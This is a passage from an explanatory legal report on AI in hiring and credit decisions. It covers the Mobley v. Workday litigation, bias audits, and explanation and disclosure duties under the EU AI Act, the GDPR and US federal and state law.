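It has also produced few audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The rules apply only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit broke the law, uses no such tool or has decided that the law does not apply.

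*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been "ineffective" between July 2023 and June 2025, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the published audits. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department has agreed to follow most of the comptroller's recommendations.

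Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so the penalties add up, but only if someone notices the violation. An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason not to publish its audit, since the audit could help a rejected candidate sue.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest US case over AI in hiring shows how hard it can be to get the data for an outcome test, even in court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools and got none. The claimants argue that the software learns from employers' existing workforces and reproduces their biases, and that his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could have signalled his race, according to Columbus'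 BIN 1230 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026).

Workday denies this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with the employer's requirements and are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". If true, that would answer a claim of direct bias well, but not a claim about proxies. The court has rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the case proceed on disparate impact.

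In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to sue together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In July 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's list of developments in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that applicants cannot bring such claims, so the question may come up again.

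Different organisations hold different parts of the evidence. On 29 May 2026 the court ruled that Workday did not have to hand over data on people who applied for jobs with its customers. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contracts make this data the employers' property, so Workday does not control it. The claimants would have to seek it from hundreds of employers.

The same order let Workday withhold its own bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A provider may therefore be able to test its model for bias through its lawyers without showing the results to the people affected. Privilege may encourage companies to test more candidly, but people outside the company can't be reassured by a test when they can't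 see its results.

In September 2026 the claimants asked the court to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group. In its filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It adds that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the claimants had obtained no data on anyone's age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

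Workday also argues that claimants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. That is a fair reason not to infer bias from rejections alone, but it is not an outcome test, because people who were hired are unlikely to have joined the case. A proper comparison would include all applicants to both groups of employers and check whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants was wider where the feature was on.

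Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### Finding the cause of a gap

After an outcome test finds a gap, explanations can help an auditor locate its cause, as group-level Shapley values did with the lender's career-gap rule. Without explanations, the auditor might have to try dozens of inputs one by one.

The Workday case would pose the same problem on a larger scale. The claimants challenge three features. Workday says two companies built them from different data and each employer configures them for itself. An overall gap in hiring would not show which feature, if any, was responsible. Explanations of each feature's scores could suggest which features to investigate.

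Attributions divide a gap among the model's inputs, so they are less useful when the problem is the target, meaning what the model is trained to predict. In the hospital's case, they might have pointed to past spending, and a developer might have deleted that input and still trained the model to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained new models on the same patients with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

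The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

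## What information does the law give deployers and people affected by a decision?

EU law gives deployers instructions from the AI system's provider and gives affected people an explanation of a decision. US law mainly gives refused borrowers a list of reasons. None of these rules entitles an applicant to see the approval rates that revealed the problem with the hypothetical lender's model. Several of the rules had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

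### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk systems include those for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. Each must come with instructions. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, these have to include:

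- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could put fundamental rights at risk
- "when appropriate", its performance for the specific people or groups on whom the deployer will use it
- "when appropriate", specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training and testing data
- "where applicable", the system's technical means of explaining its output, and information that helps the deployer interpret that output
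- the measures for human oversight, and how to collect, store and read the system's logs where this is relevant.

The figures for specific groups look like the most useful item for a bank that wants to avoid a biased model, but they may not show how many women and men a credit model approves. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider could report only how accurately the model predicts repayment for each group.

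In the loan example, suppose 10% of borrowers default, regardless of sex or career history. The provider can observe repayment only among the people the lender approved. In that group, 216 of 240 women and 324 of 360 men repaid, or 90% of each. The provider could truthfully report equal performance for women and men even though the model approves 48% of women and 72% of men.

The input specifications in the instructions might reveal more. If they show that the model takes a record of career gaps as input, a bank can ask who tends to have such gaps. The instructions matter most before the bank buys the model, because once it is in use, the bank can count its own approvals by sex if it records applicants' sex.

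The Act also requires some of the record-keeping that Kleinberg and colleagues wanted. Providers must keep technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years and retain the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The general logging rules don't expressly require a record of each applicant's protected attributes, which an investigator needs to compare groups.

### What human overseers must be able to do

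Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
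- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

These requirements address weaknesses in human review, but the experiments on biased models suggest they are hard to meet. When Goyal and colleagues showed people a chart explaining a biased loan model, their acceptance rate for women fell. In the hiring study by Wilson and colleagues, even people who thought poorly of the AI's recommendations tended to follow them. A loan officer with full authority to override refusals may still not know which ones are wrong.

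Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to tell the overseer the approval rates by group or which inputs are proxies, though this information helped most in the loan experiment. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It has no equivalent requirement for decisions about loan or job applicants.

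### When these duties start

The Digital Omnibus postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2. The sections will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields affected. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. Until the rules apply, a bank that wants figures for specific groups has to negotiate for them in its contract.

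Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, the date of the first unit also applies to every later unit of the same type and model. A provider that first sells a credit-scoring product in November 2027 could therefore sell it to new banks in 2029 without meeting Articles 13 and 14, if the design stays the same. It is less clear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

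### A refused phone contract

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives rights to people affected by decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

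A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, automatically scored her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the decision. The company appealed, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more.

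In October 2019 a federal court ruled in CK's favour. The company had given her a score and said it had assigned "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. The court found that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score.

That ruling was final, but the company gave CK no further explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged the council's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose.

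By then there were clear signs that the company had given CK false information. The score and other details she had received suggested a very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Le Merrer and Trédan had proved that a recipient cannot detect such a falsehood from a single explanation, and this one came to light only because CK had gone to court.

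The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2022 and asked, among other things, whether people must be able to check that the information they receive is accurate. The judgment came on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the ruling CK won.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The Court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly use their rights to contest it, give their view and obtain human intervention.

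Because of the word "actually", the company in CK's case could not satisfy the law by describing a calculation whose result differed from the one the phone operator received. If there were two results, the company had to explain the difference, and CK was also entitled to see the credit profile that the operator had used. The law therefore requires explanations to be clear and also faithful, as that term is used for explanation methods.

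The Court also held that an organisation cannot comply by just sending the person a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation must explain the model even if it is complex, and the person must be able to understand which of her personal data it used.

The judges suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. If the hypothetical lender were in the EU and fully automated its decisions, it could tell most of the women with career gaps that it would have approved them without the gap.

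The judgment does not specify which changes an organisation must mention, so a lender with many possible counterfactuals could comply by picking the least embarrassing one.

Companies can no longer refuse to explain a decision merely by claiming a trade secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. The Court held that EU law rules out a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

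The Vienna court's expert had listed the minimum information that CK needed. The Court of Justice did not rule on the items individually, but its reasoning affects all of them.

| What the expert said CK needed | Position after the judgment |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | She must be able to understand which of her data the company used |
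| The mathematical formula | Sending it is not enough, and the company need not always disclose the full algorithm |
| The value she received for each factor | No separate ruling, but the explanation must make the result intelligible |
| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | No separate ruling, but an account of how different data would change the result might do the same job |
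| Scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | If these include other people's data, an authority or court decides what she may see |

The first item could expose direct bias, because CK would learn whether the company had used her sex. The last item, a year of scores, comes closest to an outcome test. The expert wanted the scores so that CK could check the company's account, but if each person's sex were attached, they would also show whether women scored lower than men. An authority or court might now receive such a list, although its task under the judgment would be to rule on CK's right of access, not to look for discrimination.

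### The AI Act's right to an explanation

A lender might try to avoid the GDPR duty by having a loan officer make the final decision. The Court of Justice limited this tactic in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit agency's score as itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, covering decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of an Annex III system, so it can apply even when a human has real influence over the result.

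Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not cover AI used in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), notes in a manual for businesses that the article does not specify what information an explanation must contain.

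The hypothetical lender could probably comply by telling the refused woman that its model had recommended refusal, that the loan officer had agreed, and that the main reason was her career gap. She would learn more about who decided than she would from a counterfactual alone, but nothing about how the rule affects women in general.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113 sets that as the general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is not affected because it is in Chapter IX, Section 4, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows.

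Even so, a refused applicant cannot yet rely on this right with confidence, because Article 111(2) exempts "operators", a term that includes deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date. Since the exemption is not limited to the duties in Chapter III, a literal reading exempts the deployer of every ordinary high-risk system now in use from the whole Act, apart from the bans on certain practices. The original Act used 2 August 2026 for both the right and the exemption, so the right would have covered new systems immediately, but the Omnibus postponed only the exemption's date.

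One can reasonably argue against the literal reading. According to the recitals, the exemption is meant to give providers more time and avoid new certification, and neither purpose is a reason to deny an applicant an explanation. Under the literal reading, Article 86 would also bind almost nobody for its first sixteen months. A deployer could reply that the rules classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. Until a court settles the matter, an applicant is safer relying on the GDPR if the decision was automated.

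### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under the main requirements, quoted in the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the reasons must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The circular called these notices a tool "to prevent and identify discrimination", and many AI principles rest on the same assumption.

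A lender's notice explaining why it refused a loan can reveal direct bias, at least if the lender is honest. It could also reveal a reason so strange that a lawyer would want to investigate. But a woman refused because of a career gap would be told only that reason, as would a man with the same record.

She might not even learn how the gap affected the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it hurt the applicant. European law appears more demanding here, because the Court of Justice requires the organisation to give an intelligible account of how it used the person's data.

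The accuracy requirement also limits which explanation methods a lender can safely use for a complex model. In the loan example, conditional Shapley values gave the woman's sex a contribution of −0.06, even though the model did not use it, so naming sex as a reason would misdescribe the factors the lender scored. Independent filling avoids this error, but lenders would still have to deal with the other faults of post-hoc explanations.

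The CFPB applied these requirements to algorithms in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, as Venable (2023) summarises it, the bureau said that the duty is the same for every credit decision, even when a lender does not understand its "black-box" model well enough to comply. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form when that did not match the real one. For instance, "length of employment" would be a poor description of a one-year career gap for someone who had worked for fifteen years.

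The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It also withdrew 65 other guidance documents, including one on algorithmic scores in hiring. The bureau said it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and would reduce the burden on businesses. It also said it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance.

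Lenders that use complex models must still give accurate and specific reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), from a consumer law centre, points out that the bureau's notice did not dispute what the guidance had said. However, the bureau no longer tells lenders how the duty applies to algorithms, and it is less inclined to pursue those that breach it.

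### What a lender can do with an unequal result

In April 2026 the CFPB also issued a final rule on Regulation B, with an effective date of 21 July 2026, that changed what a borrower could do with evidence of indirect bias. The rule sets out the bureau's position that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule.

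Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Under this approach, the bureau would probably not act against the hypothetical lender, because the lender's model does not use sex and the gap in approval rates would not by itself breach ECOA.

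It is unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. State law provides another route, as the compliance publisher RiskTemplate (2026) reports that California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognise disparate impact in lending.

A lender must still disclose the career gap as a reason, but the federal bureau will not treat the rule's unequal effect on women as unlawful. The disclosed reason would be most useful for a claim of intentional discrimination, but a neutral-looking input is weak evidence of intent.

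### Colorado and California

Colorado has made a similar change. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI, would have required organisations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes what remains as narrower rules on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

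Colorado's new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. It covers seven areas, including lending, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer must describe the tool's role in the decision and make other disclosures within 30 days, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. An adverse outcome can be a refusal, a higher price or other worse terms, so someone who gets a loan at a much higher interest rate could also be entitled to a description.

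None of this applied yet in December 2026. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary regulations by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

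California has separate rules for consumers and for job applicants. In 2025 its privacy agency adopted regulations that let people ask how a business used automated technology to make a significant decision about them. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. California's privacy act also exempts much of the financial data that federal privacy law covers, so many loan applicants may gain little.

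Employment rules from California's Civil Rights Council, which took effect in October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep the related data for four years. These records would help an investigator run an outcome test, but rejected applicants do not receive them automatically.

### Would the refused woman see the approval rates?

The refused woman's position depends on where she lives and on how the lender made its decision.

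| Law | Position in December 2026 | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | In force | How the lender used her data, and perhaps what change would have reversed the refusal |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally applies, but existing systems may be exempt | The model's role and the main elements of the decision |
| ECOA and Regulation B | In force | The principal reasons, including the career gap |
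| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | The tool's role in the decision |
| California's privacy regulations | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 | How the tool reached its result, if the rules cover her loan data |

Each of these laws gives her information only about her own case, so none entitles her to know that the lender approved 48% of women and 72% of men. Those two percentages would not identify anyone among 1,000 applicants, so privacy is not a convincing reason to withhold them.

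Some laws make such comparisons possible. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many mortgage lenders to report each applicant's sex and race and the outcome of the application, and regulators publish the data in a form that protects applicants' identities. If the woman had applied for a mortgage, she or a journalist could often calculate the lender's approval rates by sex. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish comparable figures for automated hiring tools, though few have done so. But for an ordinary personal loan, she would have to persuade someone with greater powers than hers to investigate.

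In the EU, that could be a data protection authority, which can demand all the personal data and other information it needs for its work. Article 85 of the AI Act also lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. In the United States, a state regulator would be a better choice than the CFPB if the state still recognises disparate impact. The explanation she received would help with such a complaint, because the regulator would know to start with career gaps. The regulator could then ask the lender for every decision and, if recorded, each applicant's sex.

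## When must people be told that they are dealing with an AI system?

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required interaction disclosure, which tells users that they are talking to an AI system. The AI Act's duty to give notice of use, which tells people that an AI system plays a part in a decision about them, starts only in December 2027. Most people refused a loan or a job by an AI system need the notice of use.

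### Reasons for the duty

Many people can no longer tell a chatbot from a human, which makes deception easier. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50 of the AI Act is meant to reduce impersonation, manipulation, fraud and similar risks.

The Commission also wants people to adjust how much they trust what they are told. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that she has little chance of getting a loan. If she thinks an experienced employee wrote this, she may give up, but if she knows software did, she may check. This matters for bias because a chatbot could discourage women more often than men. A comparison of approval rates would not detect this, since it leaves out people who never applied.

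A third reason is that people may want to object or ask to deal with a person. In 2019 the expert group that advised the Commission on AI ethics recommended both a right to know and, where fundamental rights require it, the option of dealing with a human. Article 50 includes only the right to know. EU data protection law lets people ask for human intervention in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, but a customer who merely got poor advice from a chatbot has no such right.

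### Who must give the notice

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* emphasises that deployers have no duty under this paragraph, though they may need to cooperate to make the notice work.

If a bank buys a chatbot, the software company is the provider and has to build in the notice. A bank that develops its own chatbot and launches it under its own name is the provider, and so is a company that retrains someone else's system and launches the result as its own. The duty also applies to providers outside the EU and to open-source systems. It does not apply to systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, so researchers testing whether people can recognise an AI do not have to tell participants that they are dealing with one.

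The weakness in this division of duties is that Article 50(1) does not directly forbid a bank from hiding the notice on a chatbot it has bought. The European Commission expects providers to make sure that people receive the notice throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. An authority would probably have to ask whether the provider made the notice too easy to remove, or rely on consumer law against misleading practices.

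### What counts as direct interaction

The duty to tell people applies only to AI systems capable of a two-way exchange with a human. Chatbots, voice assistants, companion robots and avatars qualify. An out-of-office email does not qualify because it is not AI, nor does a facial-recognition gate, because nobody can converse with it. A single question and answer is enough, and the AI may start the exchange.

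Whether an interaction is direct depends on who communicates with the person. If a human customer service agent uses an AI tool to help write replies, the customer is dealing with the agent, and Article 50(1) does not apply. The European Commission tries to stop companies from abusing this distinction. The duty to disclose the AI still applies even if an employee could step in. If a service mixes human and AI messages, the AI messages must be disclosed unless a person acting as the customer's main contact has properly reviewed and sent them.

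"Properly" is hard to define here. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people mostly followed an AI's recommendations even when the bias was obvious. An employee who approves hundreds of AI-drafted replies a day may also contribute very little, but if that counted as proper review, the customer would not be told that AI was involved.

The duty does not cover systems that work in the background. The guidelines specifically exclude decision-support systems whose output a user can see but not interact with. A credit model that sends a score to a loan officer fits this description.

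### AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking, buying or negotiating, may contact people who never chose to use them. The European Commission wants an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. For example, if a landlord's AI agent messages a prospective tenant, it should identify itself as an AI acting for that landlord.

Providers often cannot predict whom an AI agent will contact. When they cannot, they should design it to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including someone who represents a company. The agent should also identify itself as an AI to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

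Naming the principal would help someone who suspects discrimination. A prospective tenant, for example, needs to know whom to complain about. But this requirement goes beyond the text of Article 50(1), which requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. A court could decide that the Commission has read too much into it.

### When the AI is obvious

Providers need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI system if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. To apply this test, a provider considers who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and then asks whether an average member of that group would realise it is AI.

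The European Commission reads the exception narrowly, so an average member of the audience must be nearly certain that they are dealing with an AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one. A human profile picture or a natural voice makes the exception harder to use. The provider cannot rely on the exception if the audience includes children, older people or others for whom the AI is less obvious.

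| AI is obvious, so no notice | AI is not obvious, so notice required |
|---|---|
| Coding assistant available only to professional developers | Helpdesk chatbot on an online platform |
| Internal assistant for trained staff who know that it is AI | Realistic avatar in virtual reality |
| Diagnostic assistant for trained health professionals | Robot pet that closely resembles a real animal |
| Computer-controlled character in a game that only one person can play | |

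*Always read the label*, by the law firm Reed Smith, advises companies to assume that general-purpose chatbots and helpdesk assistants will not qualify for the exception. This advice is strict, since most people who open a well-known chatbot presumably know it is an AI system. But a short notice takes the provider little effort, and the people who do not know are the ones most likely to be misled.

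A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, such as an AI that poses as a person in an undercover operation. It does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes, so a victim who describes an assault to a police chatbot must be told that it is an AI system.

### Form and timing

Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and to reach the person no later than the first interaction. Providers can choose the method. A chatbot might say in its opening message that it is an AI system, and a telephone assistant might say so before the conversation begins.

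The European Commission lists several methods that are insufficient on their own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions or the user manual
- a digital watermark that people cannot perceive
- a vague label such as "assistant"
- a general statement that services on a website use AI
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a tone or other sound without words.

A single prominent notice will usually be enough. The guidelines are less clear about returning users, because one passage refers to a notice before a person's first interaction with the system and another to a notice at the start of each session. Repeating the notice each session is safer.

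Some conversations also need reminders, including those with children, those in which people may become emotionally attached, and those about financial advice, insurance, health or complaints. Too many reminders could backfire, and the Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing labels they see everywhere. The system must also say that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about whether they are talking to a human.

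The rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI system don't require the provider to disclose how a chatbot treats different groups. A bank's chatbot could comply with them and still give women worse advice than men.

### Legal status and fines

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were also provisional at first. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved a draft that would be formally adopted and start to apply only once every language version was ready.

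The European Commission now appears to have formally adopted its guidelines. *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the official download page, states that the Commission "adopted these guidelines", but gives no date for a formal adoption separate from the July publication. The page was last updated on 5 November and offers 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, all except Romanian. The uncertainty has little practical effect because the duty comes from Article 50 itself.

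The Digital Omnibus provided no grace period for the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, although it gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on their output.

A chatbot that interviews and assesses job applicants can be both interactive and high-risk. Read literally, Article 111(2) would exempt such a chatbot from almost the whole Act if it was already on the market. The European Commission rejects this reading in a footnote that limits the exemption to the requirements and obligations for high-risk systems, so applicants must be told now that they are dealing with an AI system. The footnote may also help applicants who want an explanation under Article 86, but a deployer could reply that Article 86 is one of the exempted high-risk obligations.

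The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €10 million could face a fine of at most €300,000.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

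### US state laws

The United States has no general federal law that matches Article 50(1). Several states have their own rules, which differ mainly in what triggers the duty. The table describes the California, Maine and New York laws as enacted and the Utah law as amended in 2025. Legislatures are changing these laws quickly, so a company should check the current text.

| Law | Who must disclose | When |
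|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, in effect since July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot online to sell something or influence a vote | Only if they intend to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content |
| California's companion-chatbot law, in effect since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human; always for users known to be minors, with reminders at least every three hours |
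| Utah's AI disclosure law, in effect since May 2024 | Businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions | When the consumer clearly asks; licensed professionals must disclose at the start of high-risk interactions |
| Maine's chatbot law, in effect since September 2025 | Anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with consumers | If it could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it was human |
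| New York's AI companion law, in effect since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | At the start of an interaction, though not necessarily more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues |

Utah law also requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI before a user gains access, again if the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks.

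Suppose a bank's helpdesk chatbot is called Emma and has a photograph of a woman. In the EU, the provider must ensure that customers learn at the start that Emma is an AI. Maine would probably require a notice too, because the name and photograph could mislead a reasonable consumer. In Utah, the bank would generally have to tell customers only if they asked. California's bot law would apply only if the bank intended the deception that the law describes, which is hard to prove. The companion laws in California and New York exclude systems used only for customer service.

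Utah's general rule is the least useful to someone who suspects nothing, because a customer who is sure that Emma is a person will not ask. California's bot law is also limited, because it applies to deliberate deception and not to honest misunderstanding. New York's rule is the simplest to apply because it does not depend on what the user believes or the operator intends, but it covers only a narrow class of products.

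These laws protect a job applicant interviewed by a chatbot less than they protect a shopper. Maine's and Utah's general rules apply to dealings with consumers, California's bot law to sales and votes, and the companion laws to a different kind of product. None of the five clearly covers a job interview, but Article 50(1) does.

### An applicant scored in the background

Suppose the hypothetical lender is in the EU and adds a chatbot to its website to collect application details. The chatbot identifies itself as an AI, and a woman with a career gap gives it her work history. The lender's separate credit model then rejects her application.

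A woman who applies through a chatbot knows that an AI asked the questions but may assume that a person made the decision. A man who applies on a paper form gets no interaction disclosure, although the same AI model scores both applications. The disclosure covers the chatbot, which may treat everyone alike, but not the scoring model, whose career-gap rule excludes 40% of women and 10% of men.

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, even those who never interact with the system. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups using physical or behavioural data such as facial features. This duty has also applied since August 2026. It covers later analysis of a recording as well as live use, but the European Commission says that deployers need not state the purpose. The duty does not apply when a model scores an applicant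 on income and work history.

### Notice of use under the AI Act

Article 26(11) is the main provision that addresses this gap. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of Annex III systems, which include those for hiring and credit scoring, to tell people that the system is being used on them, whether it makes the decision or only assists. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty by having a loan officer sign off each refusal. There is also no exception for cases where the AI is obvious.

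However, Article 26(11) does not specify when the deployer must give notice, what form the notice should take, or whether it must include anything beyond the fact that the deployer is using the system. Article 50(5) requires information to be clear and distinguishable, but only for the duties in Article 50. A lender could try to comply with a line in its terms and conditions, although the Commission considers such a line insufficient for a chatbot.

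An applicant would benefit most from being told about the use of AI before the decision, when she could still correct her record or explain a career gap. The European Commission allows companies to combine this notice with the one telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. A lender's chatbot could therefore tell applicants that it is an AI and that another AI system will help assess their application.

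Under Article 26(7), employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, includes recruitment and selection systems among those covered. But Article 26(7) mentions only workers and their representatives, so outside applicants will probably have to rely on Article 26(11).

Telling workers' representatives about an AI system may do more to expose bias than telling individual workers. A worker who learns that software ranked her for promotion knows only her own result, while a union or works council can collect results from many workers and compare men with women. The article does not entitle representatives to the employer's figures, but they would at least know which process to investigate.

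None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and existing systems may stay exempt for longer.

### Notice under data protection law

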